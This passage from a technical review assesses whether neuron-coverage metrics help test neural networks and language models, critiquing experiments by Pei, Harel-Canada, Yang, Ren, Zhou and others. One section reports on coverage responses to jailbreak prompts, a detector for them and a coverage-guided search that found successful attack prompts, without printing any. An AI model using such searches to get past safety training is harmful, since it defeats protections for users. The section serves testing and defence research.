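Yuan and colleagues expected Test to score higher than ×10, and ×10 higher than ×1, because 10,000 photographs are more diverse than copies of 100. Kim and colleagues reply that diversity depends on the measure, and that noisy copies may produce varied neuron outputs. On CIFAR-10, they compared the average distribution of neuron outputs for the full test set with that for sets of noisy copies. The difference was very small when the 100 originals were a random sample, but almost 200 times as large when they all came from a single cluster of similar images.

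This shows that the choice of the 100 images matters, but not that the noisy copies are as good as the full test set. A set of 100 images can reproduce the average activity of the neurons and still leave out the rare cases in which the network fails. It is still reasonable to expect Test to be better than ×1 at finding faults, though this is an assumption rather than a measured result.

Yuan and colleagues also argued that the PGD and CW suites should score higher than Test, because they consist of inputs that cause errors, and that Test should score higher than AP, which is smaller and causes no errors beyond those of the original images. Many metrics ranked PGD and CW above Test, but only NLC ranked Test above AP.

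Kim and colleagues reject the assumption that a test suite that reveals more faults should also have higher coverage. In ordinary software, one test that crashes a program usually covers less code than a thorough suite in which every test passes. A suite of only unusual inputs may reveal many faults and still leave most normal behaviour untested. Adversarial examples are only one kind of test that a good suite should contain, which limits what a successful repeat of the DeepGauge experiment could prove.

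They also checked the ranking of Test and AP with mutants, which are versions of a network with deliberately planted mistakes of the kind developers make. Of 101 mutants on CIFAR-10, Test detected 44 and AP 46. AP's images lie closer to the points where the network's answer changes, so a slightly different network is more likely to classify them differently. The result shows that a suite can be useful even if the original network classifies every image in it correctly. But a difference of two mutants is too small to show that AP is the stronger suite, and Kim and colleagues don't say whether their version of AP had 1,000 images, like the original, or more.

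For future studies, they propose sequences of suites in which each suite contains all the tests of the one before. The larger suite can then never be worse at revealing faults, so no one has to assume the right order. But any criterion that never falls as a suite grows will never put such suites in the wrong order, and counting the tests would work just as well. Nested suites can show how sensitive a metric is to additional tests, but to show that it measures more than size, researchers also need suites of equal size that differ in the faults they reveal. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing suites with different abilities to reveal real or planted faults, which would meet that need if the suites were also the same size.

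Such a study needs a good collection of faults. Kim and colleagues write that coverage experiments have mostly used adversarial examples and rarely ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong. The rankings by Feng and colleagues are an exception. Developers also count mistakes in the code or training settings as faults, and no comprehensive benchmark of real faults exists for neural networks. Until there is one, mutants are the most practical substitute, as they were for Inozemtseva and Holmes in ordinary software.

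Planting mistakes may still not reveal a problem that *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises. High neuron coverage suggests that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned, but a test set can achieve this by sharing the gaps and biases of the training set. Suppose neither set for a steering network contains any snow. The network may have no neuron that responds specifically to snow, so leaving snow out of the tests lowers NC little or not at all. Adding snowy images might push some neurons out of their ranges and raise SNAC, but the original suite's score wouldn't show that those images are missing. A tester would have to find that gap by comparing the images with the roads the car will drive on.

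## Does generating tests to raise the score find more faults?

A coverage score can also guide the creation of new tests. A program alters existing inputs, checks which neurons they activate and tries to activate neurons that no test has reached yet. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that, in ordinary software, coverage is more useful for choosing the next test than for grading a finished suite. Neuron coverage (NC) might therefore help generate tests even if it grades suites poorly. To test this, researchers have to compare a search guided by coverage with the same search without that guidance.

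### DeepXplore's search

DeepXplore tests several networks trained for the same task, such as three versions of LeNet. It starts from a seed, an unlabelled input that all the networks put in the same class. It picks one network at random and alters the input until the networks no longer agree. At least one of them must be wrong, so nobody has to label the new input by hand. The method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share.

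Pei and colleagues combine this aim with coverage in a single number that the search tries to raise:

```
objective(x) = (sum of F_k(x)[c] over all networks k except j)
               − λ1 × F_j(x)[c]
               + λ2 × out(n, x)
```

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, j is the network picked at random, and n is a randomly chosen neuron that no generated test has activated yet. The first two lines reward disagreement among the networks, and the last rewards a high output from neuron n. A larger λ2 gives coverage more weight.

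Suppose three networks classify a picture as a car. The table compares two possible changes to the picture, with λ1 = 1 and invented values:

| | Other two networks, added up | Picked network | Neuron n | Objective, λ2 = 0 | Objective, λ2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1.75 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Change A | 1.72 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1.32 | 1.42 |
| Change B | 1.72 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |

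Change A moves the chosen network closer to a different answer, while change B raises the neuron's activation more. The objective is higher for A at λ2 = 0 and for B at λ2 = 1. A larger λ2 therefore trades some progress towards a disagreement for coverage.

DeepXplore changes the input by gradient ascent. It calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the objective, and moves the input a step in the direction that raises the objective. It then picks another uncovered neuron and repeats the process. It adds the input to the suite only when the networks disagree, and then marks the neurons that the input activates as covered.

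With 2,000 seeds per run, this search found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of the fifteen networks. But λ2 was 0.1 or 0.5 in all these runs, so the totals don't show how much coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues also retrained the LeNet networks with 100 of DeepXplore's inputs and gained 1% to 3% more accuracy than with random or adversarial inputs. They did not repeat the retraining with inputs generated at λ2 = 0.

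### What the coverage term adds

Pei and colleagues did switch the coverage term off in one experiment on MNIST. They ran the search three times with 2,000 seeds and a threshold of t = 0.25. To measure how diverse the tests were, they used the L1 distance between each generated image and its seed, which adds up the changes in all the pixels:

| Run | λ2 | NC | Mean distance from seed | Disagreements |
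|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 69.4% | 237.9 | 871 |
| 1 | 1 | 70.6% | 283.3 | 776 |
| 2 | 0 | 66.7% | 194.6 | 789 |
| 2 | 1 | 67.8% | 253.2 | 680 |
| 3 | 0 | 68.9% | 170.8 | 734 |
| 3 | 1 | 70.2% | 182.7 | 658 |

In every run, the coverage term raised NC by just over one percentage point and moved the images further from their seeds, but the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. If each disagreement counts as a fault, the search found fewer faults with the coverage term than without it.

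Pei and colleagues explain the drop as a trade-off for greater variety. They point out that tiny changes to one failing image can produce many failures with the same cause, and they argue that the coverage term directs the search towards different causes. That may be right, but they did not count causes. Distance from the seed is a poor substitute for that count, because three identical images can all lie far from their seed. Three images with small changes in different places can also expose three different mistakes while staying close to it.

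The distance means even less here because of how DeepXplore altered the images. Pei and colleagues write that, apart from their gallery of example pictures, all their image experiments changed only the lighting, making the whole image lighter or darker. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the distances in the first run correspond to an average change of 0.30 per pixel without the coverage term and 0.36 with it. The "more diverse" images were therefore just those whose brightness changed more.

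A slower search could produce the same effect. Pei and colleagues timed DeepXplore's search for a first disagreement at λ2 = 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The time rose with every increase in λ2 on all five datasets, for example from 0.19 to 0.26 seconds on MNIST. If the coverage term makes the search take more steps before the networks disagree, the image will usually end up further from its seed, whether or not it exposes a new kind of mistake.

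The distances also differed widely between runs, and the third run with the coverage term had a lower average than the first two without it. Counting the different confusions among the disagreements, such as a 4 read as a 9 or a 3 read as an 8, would measure variety more directly. The experiment does show that the coverage term raises coverage, since fewer tests reached a slightly higher NC. If the percentages refer to all 468 neurons of the three LeNet networks, the gain was five or six neurons.

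### Coverage as a filter

Later tools mostly use coverage to decide which altered inputs to keep. They change an input at random, run the result through the network and, if it covers something new, keep it as a starting point for further changes. DeepTest does this with NC and road images, using changes such as shifts and rotations. It checks the network's answers against rules, for example that a slightly altered image should lead to nearly the same steering angle. DeepHunter uses DeepGauge's metrics instead of NC. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) lists nine kinds of change it can make: contrast, brightness, individual pixel values, noise, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation and blurring. According to *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), ADAPT also tries to increase coverage on the DeepGauge metrics, using several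 strategies that it adapts during the search.

The strictness of such a filter depends on the metric. When Feng and colleagues ordered the MNIST images by added coverage, NC at t = 0.75 soon stopped rising, so a filter based on it would reject almost every further ordinary image. KMNC kept rising through most of the test set, so a filter based on it would keep far more images. Either filter helps find faults only if the inputs it keeps lead to more failures than the inputs it rejects.

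### Spreading activity across neurons

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They took the CW and PGD attacks and added a term that spreads activity more evenly across the neurons of a layer. For CW, the search then looks for the change δ that minimises

```
α × L(x + δ) + size(δ) + λ × (sum of D(layer) over the chosen layers)
```

L is low when the network gives a wrong answer, and α sets how much that counts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a layer's outputs are from being equal. In the example network, test x3 gives outputs of 12, 0 and 3 in layer A, or shares of 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The divergence of these shares from an even split is 0.60, compared with 0.01 for outputs of 6, 4 and 5. Spreading activity more evenly tends to lift inactive neurons above the threshold, although D doesn't contain NC.

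The researchers used four networks for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and two DAVE-2 steering networks. They varied λ (from 0 to 100,000), the layers they targeted and the attack settings, which produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each. Because every suite had the same number of images, suite size can't explain a higher score, although it could in the DeepGauge experiment. Averaged over the networks, NC rose by 5% to 23% of its original value, depending on the threshold. At t = 0.75, however, the suites for both steering networks had slightly to clearly lower NC on average than the original images.

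Harel-Canada and colleagues then calculated how NC correlated with three qualities of a suite. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7 in size. Each quality had 64 results:

| Quality | Strong positive correlation with NC | Negative correlation with NC |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread over output classes | 3 | 21 |

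### Reading the 64 correlations

The 64 defect-detection results cover eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds (0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75). Because 33 of them are negative, Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising NC is likely to harm defect detection. But many of the correlations are close to zero, and the 33 almost certainly include some that are not statistically significant, since the positive, negative and missing results add up to all 64. Of the correlations larger than 0.3 in size, eight are positive and ten are negative. This is good evidence that higher NC is not reliably associated with more successful attacks, but weak evidence that it is associated with fewer.

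The 64 results are also not independent, because the researchers computed NC at all four thresholds for the same suites. Both strong positive correlations (0.76 and 0.75) come from one network under the CW attack, at t = 0.2 and t = 0.5. At t = 0, the correlation for the same suites is −0.67. For these suites, a tester's choice of threshold would determine whether defects appeared to increase or decrease with coverage.

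The researchers measured naturalness with two automatic scores. The Inception Score is high if another image network clearly assigns each picture to a class and finds many classes across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much the features of a set of images differ from those of the originals, so lower is better. They left out MNIST because both scores were designed for natural photographs. Four networks, two attacks, four thresholds and two scores again gave 64 results.

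The evidence against raising NC is stronger here. Ten correlations of at least 0.7 link higher NC with less natural images, and only one links it with more natural images. One suite with an NC of 0.33 at t = 0.2 had an FID of 2.96 and visibly noisier images than a suite with an NC of 0.29, which had an FID of 0.10. But FID, like DeepXplore's L1 distance, also measures distance from the original images, though in a different way. Pei and colleagues treated greater distance as a benefit, while Harel-Canada and colleagues treated it as a drawback. The second view makes more sense for a tester who wants realistic failures.

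The third quality is how evenly the network's answers spread over the classes:

```
evenness = −(p1 × log p1 + ... + pC × log pC) / log C
```

Here C is the number of classes and p1 to pC are their shares of the answers. The score is 1 if all classes are equally common and 0 if the network gives the same answer every time. Harel-Canada and colleagues write that increasing NC creates bias towards certain classes. Their counts don't support this as a general rule, because 39 of the 64 results are zero or positive, compared with 21 negative ones. (The other four are missing.)

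A separate demonstration on MNIST provides better evidence. Some digits activate more neurons than others, and 8 usually activates the most. The researchers took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise NC at t = 0.2 by about 40%, to 0.34. The network then labelled 45% of the images as 8. They report an evenness of 0.26, but with 45% of the answers in one of ten classes, evenness cannot fall below 0.30, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Even so, the demonstration shows how a search can raise NC by pushing many images towards a single class instead of adding variety.

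Harel-Canada and colleagues made similar calculations for suites from DeepXplore and DeepTest. No DeepXplore correlation was strong enough to support NC on any of the three qualities, and only one DeepTest correlation was, for evenness. Many of the generated images were road scenes turned completely white, with the original steering angle kept as the correct answer. A network's error on such an image doesn't matter, because neither a person nor a program could steer by it.

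### Is attack success a measure of defects?

Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their finding as a lack of correlation, not causation. They don't claim that NC is useless, but they warn against making it the objective of a test generator. In the abstract they go further and write that increasing NC makes it harder to generate an effective test suite.

Part of their data comes from a direct intervention, because the researchers set the weight λ themselves. The average share of successful attacks fell from 65% at λ = 0 to 53% at λ = 1 and 35% at λ = 100,000, so adding the coverage term did reduce the number of failures. But almost any additional goal would make an attack less effective, because the search has to satisfy both goals with the same small change to the image. A term that pushed the neurons towards a random pattern might have lowered the success rate just as much. Without such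 a control, we can't tell whether coverage is a particularly bad second goal.

The researchers treat attack success, the share of altered images that the network gets wrong, as the rate of defect detection. This counts every failed image as a separate defect, even if all 100 images in a suite expose the same weakness. Attack success also measures how well an attack works from a given starting image, and Li and colleagues had already found adversarial examples throughout the space that coverage criteria divide up. A suite with 50 failures of 20 different kinds would score lower than one with 65 failures of a single kind, though it might be more useful to a developer.

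The measure is even cruder for the steering networks. The researchers divide the range from −25° to 25° into 25 intervals of 2° and count an error when the steering angle moves to a different interval. A change from 0.9° to 1.1° can therefore count as an error, while the larger change from −0.9° to 0.9° does not.

DeepXplore defended coverage on the grounds that it finds fewer but more varied failures. Failures did become fewer in both experiments, but neither measured whether their causes were more varied, so this defence remains untested. Harel-Canada and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single image containing both satisfies NC for these neurons, and adding an image of either one alone would not raise their coverage further.

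### Coverage-guided and gradient-based tests

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, with PGD, an attack that ignores coverage. According to Yang and colleagues' account of the study, DeepHunter was less effective than PGD both at uncovering defects and at making networks more robust.

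Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison, adding a dataset of satellite images, a larger network and a second attack, FGSM. They again measured defects by the share of generated images that a network misclassified. This share was significantly higher for the attacks than for the coverage-guided methods (p < 0.001), but the paper doesn't report the misclassification rates, so readers can't tell how large the difference was.

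The result helps a tester choose a tool, but it doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. PGD and FGSM use the gradient to move directly towards a wrong answer, while DeepHunter makes random changes and selects among the results. A random search would probably do worse than a directed one, whatever criterion it used to select. Measuring the coverage filter's contribution would require running DeepHunter with and without the filter, using the same changes and the same computing time.

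Yang and colleagues also tested whether changes such as rotation and blurring limit how many failures DeepHunter finds. They built one version that could only adjust an image's contrast and brightness or add noise, and another that could only shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur it. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many failures they found (p = 0.45), which does not support that explanation.

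### Do tests that raise coverage make better training data?

One part of the replication comes close to the missing control. Yang and colleagues altered images in the same way to make two groups, one that raised coverage and one that did not, and kept only images that the network misclassified. They then retrained networks on each group and compared the results on eleven measures, including accuracy under attack and the network's confidence in its wrong answers.

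None of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. If coverage identified especially valuable failures, the group that raised coverage should have produced better networks. But a lack of significance doesn't show that the groups were equally good, particularly as two p-values were as low as 0.079 and the paper doesn't report how large the differences were. The procedure also added every image that qualified, so the two groups may have had different sizes.

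Yang and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which Yan and colleagues added increasing numbers of coverage-raising failures to the training data. Yang and colleagues found that none of the quality measures rose or fell steadily as coverage increased, and concluded that quality does not improve with coverage. But a steady trend is a demanding standard because retraining involves chance, so a measure could improve overall and still drop once or twice.

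Wang and colleagues propose replacing coverage with a measure based on the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Their tool, RobOT, calculates how much further the loss could rise if the input changed slightly:

```
first-order loss = ε × length of the gradient of the loss
```

Here ε is the largest change allowed. A value near zero means the test is already close to the worst case in its neighbourhood. Wang and colleagues argue that such tests are especially useful for retraining, because a network that learns to handle the worst case should also handle milder ones. RobOT collects tests with both low and high values, so the retraining data include strong and weak attacks.

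They ran RobOT's generator and ADAPT for 20 minutes each, retrained the networks on the results and measured how much their accuracy on FGSM and PGD examples rose:

| Dataset | Tests from ADAPT | Tests from RobOT | Gain with ADAPT | Gain with RobOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8,943 | 7,226 | 54.4% | 68.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21,872 | 18,527 | 27.2% | 69.0% |
| SVHN | 33,692 | 24,864 | 34.5% | 40.0% |
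| CIFAR-10 | 6,947 | 4,050 | 20.5% | 27.4% |
| Average | 17,864 | 13,667 | 34.2% | 51.1% |

ADAPT produced more tests than RobOT on every dataset, but retraining on them helped less. Wang and colleagues observed that ADAPT tends to generate many tests around the same seed to raise coverage, and not all of these are useful for retraining. The average gap is larger than the usual one because it includes a difference of 42 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the difference was only five to seven points. Wang and colleagues were also evaluating their own tool, RobOT, against attacks that work by raising the loss, which is the quantity RobOT's measure tracks.

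*Themis* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) guides its search by sensitivity, which is how much neurons' outputs change when an input changes slightly. Huang and colleagues report that their tool found 3.78 times as many faults as four earlier techniques, including DeepXplore and DeepGauge. A fault here is an altered input, such as a photograph with added raindrops, that receives a different answer from the original. They compared the techniques when each had reached 100% on its own coverage measure. Some measures reach 100% after far fewer tests than others, so part of the gap may come from the number of tests. Comparing the techniques after the same number of tests would show which one finds faults more efficiently.

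### Do coverage-guided tests find different faults?

The best argument in these studies for coverage-guided tools is that attacks don't replace them. Yang and colleagues retrained networks on examples from gradient-based attacks, then evaluated the networks on DeepHunter's tests. Accuracy on those tests was lower than before retraining (p = 0.024), which agrees with what Yan and colleagues had found. Wang and colleagues saw a similar gap with other tools. After retraining on attack examples, their CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified an average of only 19% of DeepXplore's tests and 18% of ADAPT's.

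Yan and colleagues attributed the gap to changes such as rotation, which gradient-based attacks cannot make. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the version of DeepHunter that changes only pixel values. Retraining on attack examples protected no better against the resulting tests than against rotated or blurred images. They inferred that coverage-guided testing and gradient-based attacks find different defects even when they make the same kinds of change.

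However, the methods change images differently. PGD and FGSM can shift each pixel separately, within a fixed limit, to exploit the weights of one network. DeepHunter may darken the whole picture or add random noise, and a network that has learned to resist small targeted shifts may still fail on a dark picture. A tester would find that failure by darkening images at random, without measuring any neurons. Developers therefore have good reason to test with such changes as well as attacks, but these experiments give no evidence that the coverage score helps choose among them.

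## Do the metrics carry over to transformers and language models?

Neuron coverage (NC) and DeepGauge's metrics are calculated from a list of neurons and one output per neuron for each test. A tester gets both for an image network by deciding how to treat channels, but transformers, the networks behind today's language models, require more decisions. Guo and colleagues list applying coverage-guided testing to other tasks and models as one of the field's open challenges.

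A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. Each layer adds its result to the token's vector. To write text, the model predicts the next token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

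### Which outputs count as neurons?

The inner units of the feed-forward layer are the closest match to neurons in an ordinary network, because each has an activation function. The language model Llama-2-7B has 32 blocks, each with 11,008 of these units. The feed-forward layer then reduces their outputs to 4,096 numbers, the length of a token's vector. An attention layer has several heads, which combine tokens in different ways. Together, the heads also output 4,096 numbers, which a weight matrix turns into another 4,096.

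Ren and colleagues count all four sets of numbers as neurons. They leave out the intermediate values that attention uses to decide which tokens to combine. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, count only the final outputs of the two layers and score each kind of layer separately. For Llama-2-7B, the choices give these totals:

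| Outputs counted as neurons | Total |
|---|---|
| Inner feed-forward units only | 352,256 |
| Final outputs of both layers (Zhou and colleagues) | 262,144 |
| All four sets (Ren and colleagues) | 745,472 |

More than half of the neurons in the largest count have no activation function, so there is less reason to expect each one to represent a single feature. As with AlexNet's channels, a developer could also mix the outputs of one attention head and undo the mixing in the next weight matrix, which would change the coverage but not the text the model generates.

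### How should a tester combine the tokens?

A neuron in a transformer has a separate output for every token. Suppose a model reads the four tokens "The film was dreadful", and a tester records four neurons:

| Neuron | The | film | was | dreadful | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| d2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| d3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
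| d4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

At t = 0.5, the maximum covers d1, d2 and d3, so NC is 3/4. The mean covers only d2, so NC is 1/4. Using the last token alone also gives 1/4, but the covered neuron is d1.

Ren and colleagues average a neuron's activation over all input tokens, much as image metrics average a channel over an image. As with images, a strong response in one place may have little effect on the mean: twelve more tokens to which d1 doesn't respond would lower its mean from 0.4 to 0.1. A mean over few tokens also varies more than a mean over many, so very short texts are more likely to push a neuron outside its profiled range.

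Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *LeCov* that existing criteria ignore how a model's activity changes as it generates an answer. Their version of NC counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds the threshold at any step, so longer answers have more chances to cover it. A stricter version requires the output to exceed the threshold more than r times in the same answer.

Zhou and colleagues measure coverage at the last token of the prompt because, in the models they tested, it is the only prompt token with access to the whole prompt. They also measured coverage at the tokens that followed, and in the three larger models the difference between attack prompts and harmless paraphrases shrank as the answer got longer. The last prompt token is therefore best for telling these prompts apart, but coverage there may not help detect a false statement later in an answer.

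### What replaces the training data?

Three of DeepGauge's metrics (KMNC, NBC and SNAC) need each neuron's range on the training data. Zhou and colleagues left out all three because profiling on all the training data would take too long. They also say that saving the internal outputs for 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes. Profiling doesn't require saving those outputs. It stores only each neuron's minimum and maximum, or about 1.5 million numbers for the largest neuron count above. The main obstacle is computing time, because running a model once on its training data takes roughly a third of the computation of training it. Many developers also don't publish their training data.

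Ren and colleagues did compute the three metrics. Their SNAC scores for 5,000 ordinary texts were 45.1% on Llama-2, 49.9% on BERT and 49.8% on T5. By the chance formula m/(m + n), profiling the full training sets for their classification tasks (25,000 to 550,000 texts) would give scores between 1% and 17%, while profiling 5,000 texts would give 50%. They mention sample sizes of 1,000 and 5,000, so they probably profiled a small sample. If so, these scores mostly reflect the size of the profile and reveal little about the tests.

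The storage required depends on the metric, as it does for image networks. For a model with 745,472 neurons, KMNC needs about 76 million entries at k = 100 and 7.5 billion at k = 10,000. Neural Coverage (NLC), which tracks how neurons vary together, needs an entry for every pair of neurons in a layer, so a layer of 11,008 neurons needs about 121 million. Ren and colleagues left out top-k coverage because of the computing resources it requires, but Zhou and colleagues considered it practical.

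### Erroneous texts and noisy texts

Ren and colleagues ran the comparison that DeepGauge's experiment lacked. They took 5,000 test texts that a model classified correctly and altered them in two ways. The noisy copies contained small edits that did not change the model's answer, such as "Htow" for "How". The adversarial copies contained similar edits that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". Each set had 5,000 texts, so suite size could not explain any difference in coverage between them.

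The models came from three families. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, read a text and classify it. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-2 and Llama-2, write text one token at a time. Encoder-decoder models, such as T5, read one text and write another. The researchers trained them further for four classification tasks (news topics, film reviews, question matching and logical inference) and two writing tasks (translation and summarisation).

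The abstract refers to six criteria and the introduction to seven, because the introduction lists NLC+ as separate from NLC. NLC+ is the version of NLC that ignores tests that would lower the score. Another of the seven, causality-aware coverage, measures how many of the connections between neurons in neighbouring layers the tests can recover. NC and KMNC have three settings each, so the seven criteria give 11 settings in total.

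The table shows how many percentage points each set of altered texts added to the score of the original 5,000, averaged over the three families:

| Metric | Setting | Noisy texts | Adversarial texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | t = 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NC | t = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| NC | t = 0.75 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| KMNC | k = 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| KMNC | k = 50 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| KMNC | k = 100 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| NBC | original bounds | 20.6 | 20.6 |
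| SNAC | original bound | 20.6 | 21.2 |
| NLC | – | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| NLC+ | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Causality-aware coverage | three layers | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Ren and colleagues report in their abstract that errors added a further 0.32% to coverage, but give 0.28% in one passage of their results. For NC and DeepGauge's metrics alone, the average effect calculated from the published values is 0.27 percentage points. By any of these figures, nearly all the added coverage came from altering the texts, whether or not the model then made a mistake. The choice of attack mattered more than whether the model made a mistake. T5's SNAC rose to 70.2% with one attack but only to 66.7% with another.

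The difference was larger than average in one case, decoder-only models at t = 0.75, where adversarial texts added 4.1 points to NC and noisy texts added 1.9 (p = 0.002). Several other differences were statistically significant, although each test used only five repeated samples. But an attack may have to alter a text more than random noise does before the model errs, so even the small remaining difference could come from the size of the changes.

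### Do the scores reflect variety?

The metrics did better at distinguishing varied suites from repetitive ones. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two sets of altered copies of a small selection, one of 5,000 copies and one larger. They expected the different texts to score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. In a second experiment, on classification tasks only, they compared 2,500 texts of one class, 5,000 of the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. They expected coverage to rise in that order.

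The table shows how often the scores followed the expected order. Each case is one setting on one model:

| Metric | Different texts or copies, classification | Different texts or copies, writing | One class or two |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| KMNC | 8 of 9 | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| NBC | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| SNAC | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| NLC and NLC+ | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
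| Causality-aware coverage | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| All | 26 of 33 | 18 of 22 | 30 of 33 |

NC and DeepGauge's metrics together account for 20 of 24 cases in the first column, 15 of 16 in the second and 22 of 24 in the third. Most of NC's failures occurred at low thresholds, where BERT's coverage was at or near 100% for every suite. One of the 26 successes is a mistake, because NLC+ on T5 scored lower for the different texts (0.479) than for the larger set of copies (0.481). The paper also gives the total for the first two columns as 44 of 56, although there are only 55 cases.

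The 5,000 texts of one class cannot score lower on NC or DeepGauge's metrics than the 2,500 if they include them. Comparing one class with two at equal size is more informative. On Llama-2, using two classes instead of one raised SNAC from 32.7% to 45.1%, but raised NC at t = 0.75 only from 34.7% to 37.1%. However, the model classified all these texts correctly, so a tester could have found the same difference by counting how many different answers it gave.

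Xie and colleagues report a similar pattern for question-answering models. They generated 1,000 tests from 100 starting questions, which they drew from one, two, three or all categories of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to provoke false answers. On Llama-2-7B, their version of NC rose from 90.8% with one category to 99.6% with all of them, and their version of top-k coverage rose from 18.8% to 32.1%.

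### Ordinary and harmful prompts

Zhou and colleagues examined whether coverage responds to prompts that ask for harmful content. They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and replaced 500 of them with paraphrases of other prompts in the suite, with plainly harmful requests, or with attack prompts worded to get round a model's refusal. The table shows the average change in coverage over four models, as a percentage of the original score:

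| Replacement | NC, attention | NC, feed-forward | TKNC, attention | TKNC, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | −4.0 | −3.6 | −5.6 | −11.0 |
| Plainly harmful requests | −0.1 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −4.5 |
| Attack prompts | 10.7 | −0.5 | 5.6 | 0.8 |

Because the suites were the same size, the drop in both metrics with paraphrases is good evidence that they respond to repetition. The results for attack prompts depend on which neurons are counted. NC rose by 10.7% for attention outputs and fell slightly for feed-forward outputs.

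The rise in attention coverage doesn't show that NC detects failures. Coverage also rose, by 5% and 18%, in the two of the four models that had no safety training and so no trained refusals to bypass. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and instructions in the attack prompts may contribute. Testing harmless prompts written in the same unusual style would show how much of the rise comes from the wording.

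NC also needed a different threshold for each model, from 0.1 for the smallest to 50 for the largest, because their outputs differ in scale. Top-k patterns were again of little use, because nearly every prompt produced a new one. On the attention outputs at k = 1, the 1,500 ordinary prompts produced between 1,474 and 1,500 different patterns, and 500 paraphrases added almost 500 more.

The number of active neurons can still help identify individual attack prompts. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on the number of active attention outputs in each block. Its accuracy in distinguishing attack prompts from ordinary ones averaged 93.6% across three models and several datasets. On Pythia-12B, however, it wrongly flagged 18% of harmless questions from a collection not used in training. Classifying prompts also differs from scoring a test suite, because the classifier learns from labelled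 examples which levels of activity are suspicious.

### Does coverage help generate better text tests?

Ren and colleagues altered 1,000 texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words, until they had 10,000 new texts. In the guided versions, the program kept a text for further changes if it raised coverage:

| Guidance | Texts that made the model err |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
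| NC | 1,604 |
| NBC | 1,815 |
| SNAC | 1,801 |
| Any of the three | 2,045 |

The combined version raised the share of errors from 15.89% to 20.45%. The abstract gives this increase as 4.56%, meaning percentage points; the search found 29% more errors. The 3.35% in the introduction matches none of the published results. NC alone added only 15 errors, which could easily be chance.

The gain may come from changing texts repeatedly rather than from coverage itself. The unguided version apparently altered only the original texts, while the guided versions could also alter texts they had already changed. Repeated changes take a text further from the original, and the combined version kept the most texts for further changes. A fair control would keep randomly chosen texts at the same rate as the guided versions.

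Xie and colleagues included a control of this kind, which kept or discarded new questions at random. On Llama-2-7B and a set of general-knowledge questions, 60% of the tests from the random search produced a defect, compared with 86% when their version of NC guided the search. That version had the highest success rate in six of eight combinations of model and dataset. This is the best result for coverage guidance on language models, but the changes made to the questions included deleting, inserting and swapping random words. Ren and colleagues ruled out swaps because they can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Some of the "defects" may therefore be reasonable answers to garbled questions.

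Coverage gave mixed results as a way to choose among existing tests. Xie and colleagues ranked prompts by coverage and reported an error score for each ranking, where lower is better. On trivia questions for Vicuna, a chatbot based on Llama, the stricter version of NC scored 0.44 and a random order about 0.51. On prompts that might provoke toxic text, the three neuron-based criteria scored about 0.95 and a random order about 0.84. The toxic-text score is probably the share of chosen prompts that provoked no toxic text, in which case the prompts chosen by coverage produced only about a third as many failures as those chosen at random.

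Zhou and colleagues report that a search guided by coverage found 92 successful attack prompts out of 250, while random selection found 31. But the guided search was already ahead by six to two in the first round, apparently before coverage had selected anything. Both searches started from only five prompts, so an early lead due to chance could have grown over later rounds.

### How large were the models?

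The three studies covered models from 12 million to 27 billion weights:

| Study | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | ALBERT, 12 million | Llama-2, 7 billion |
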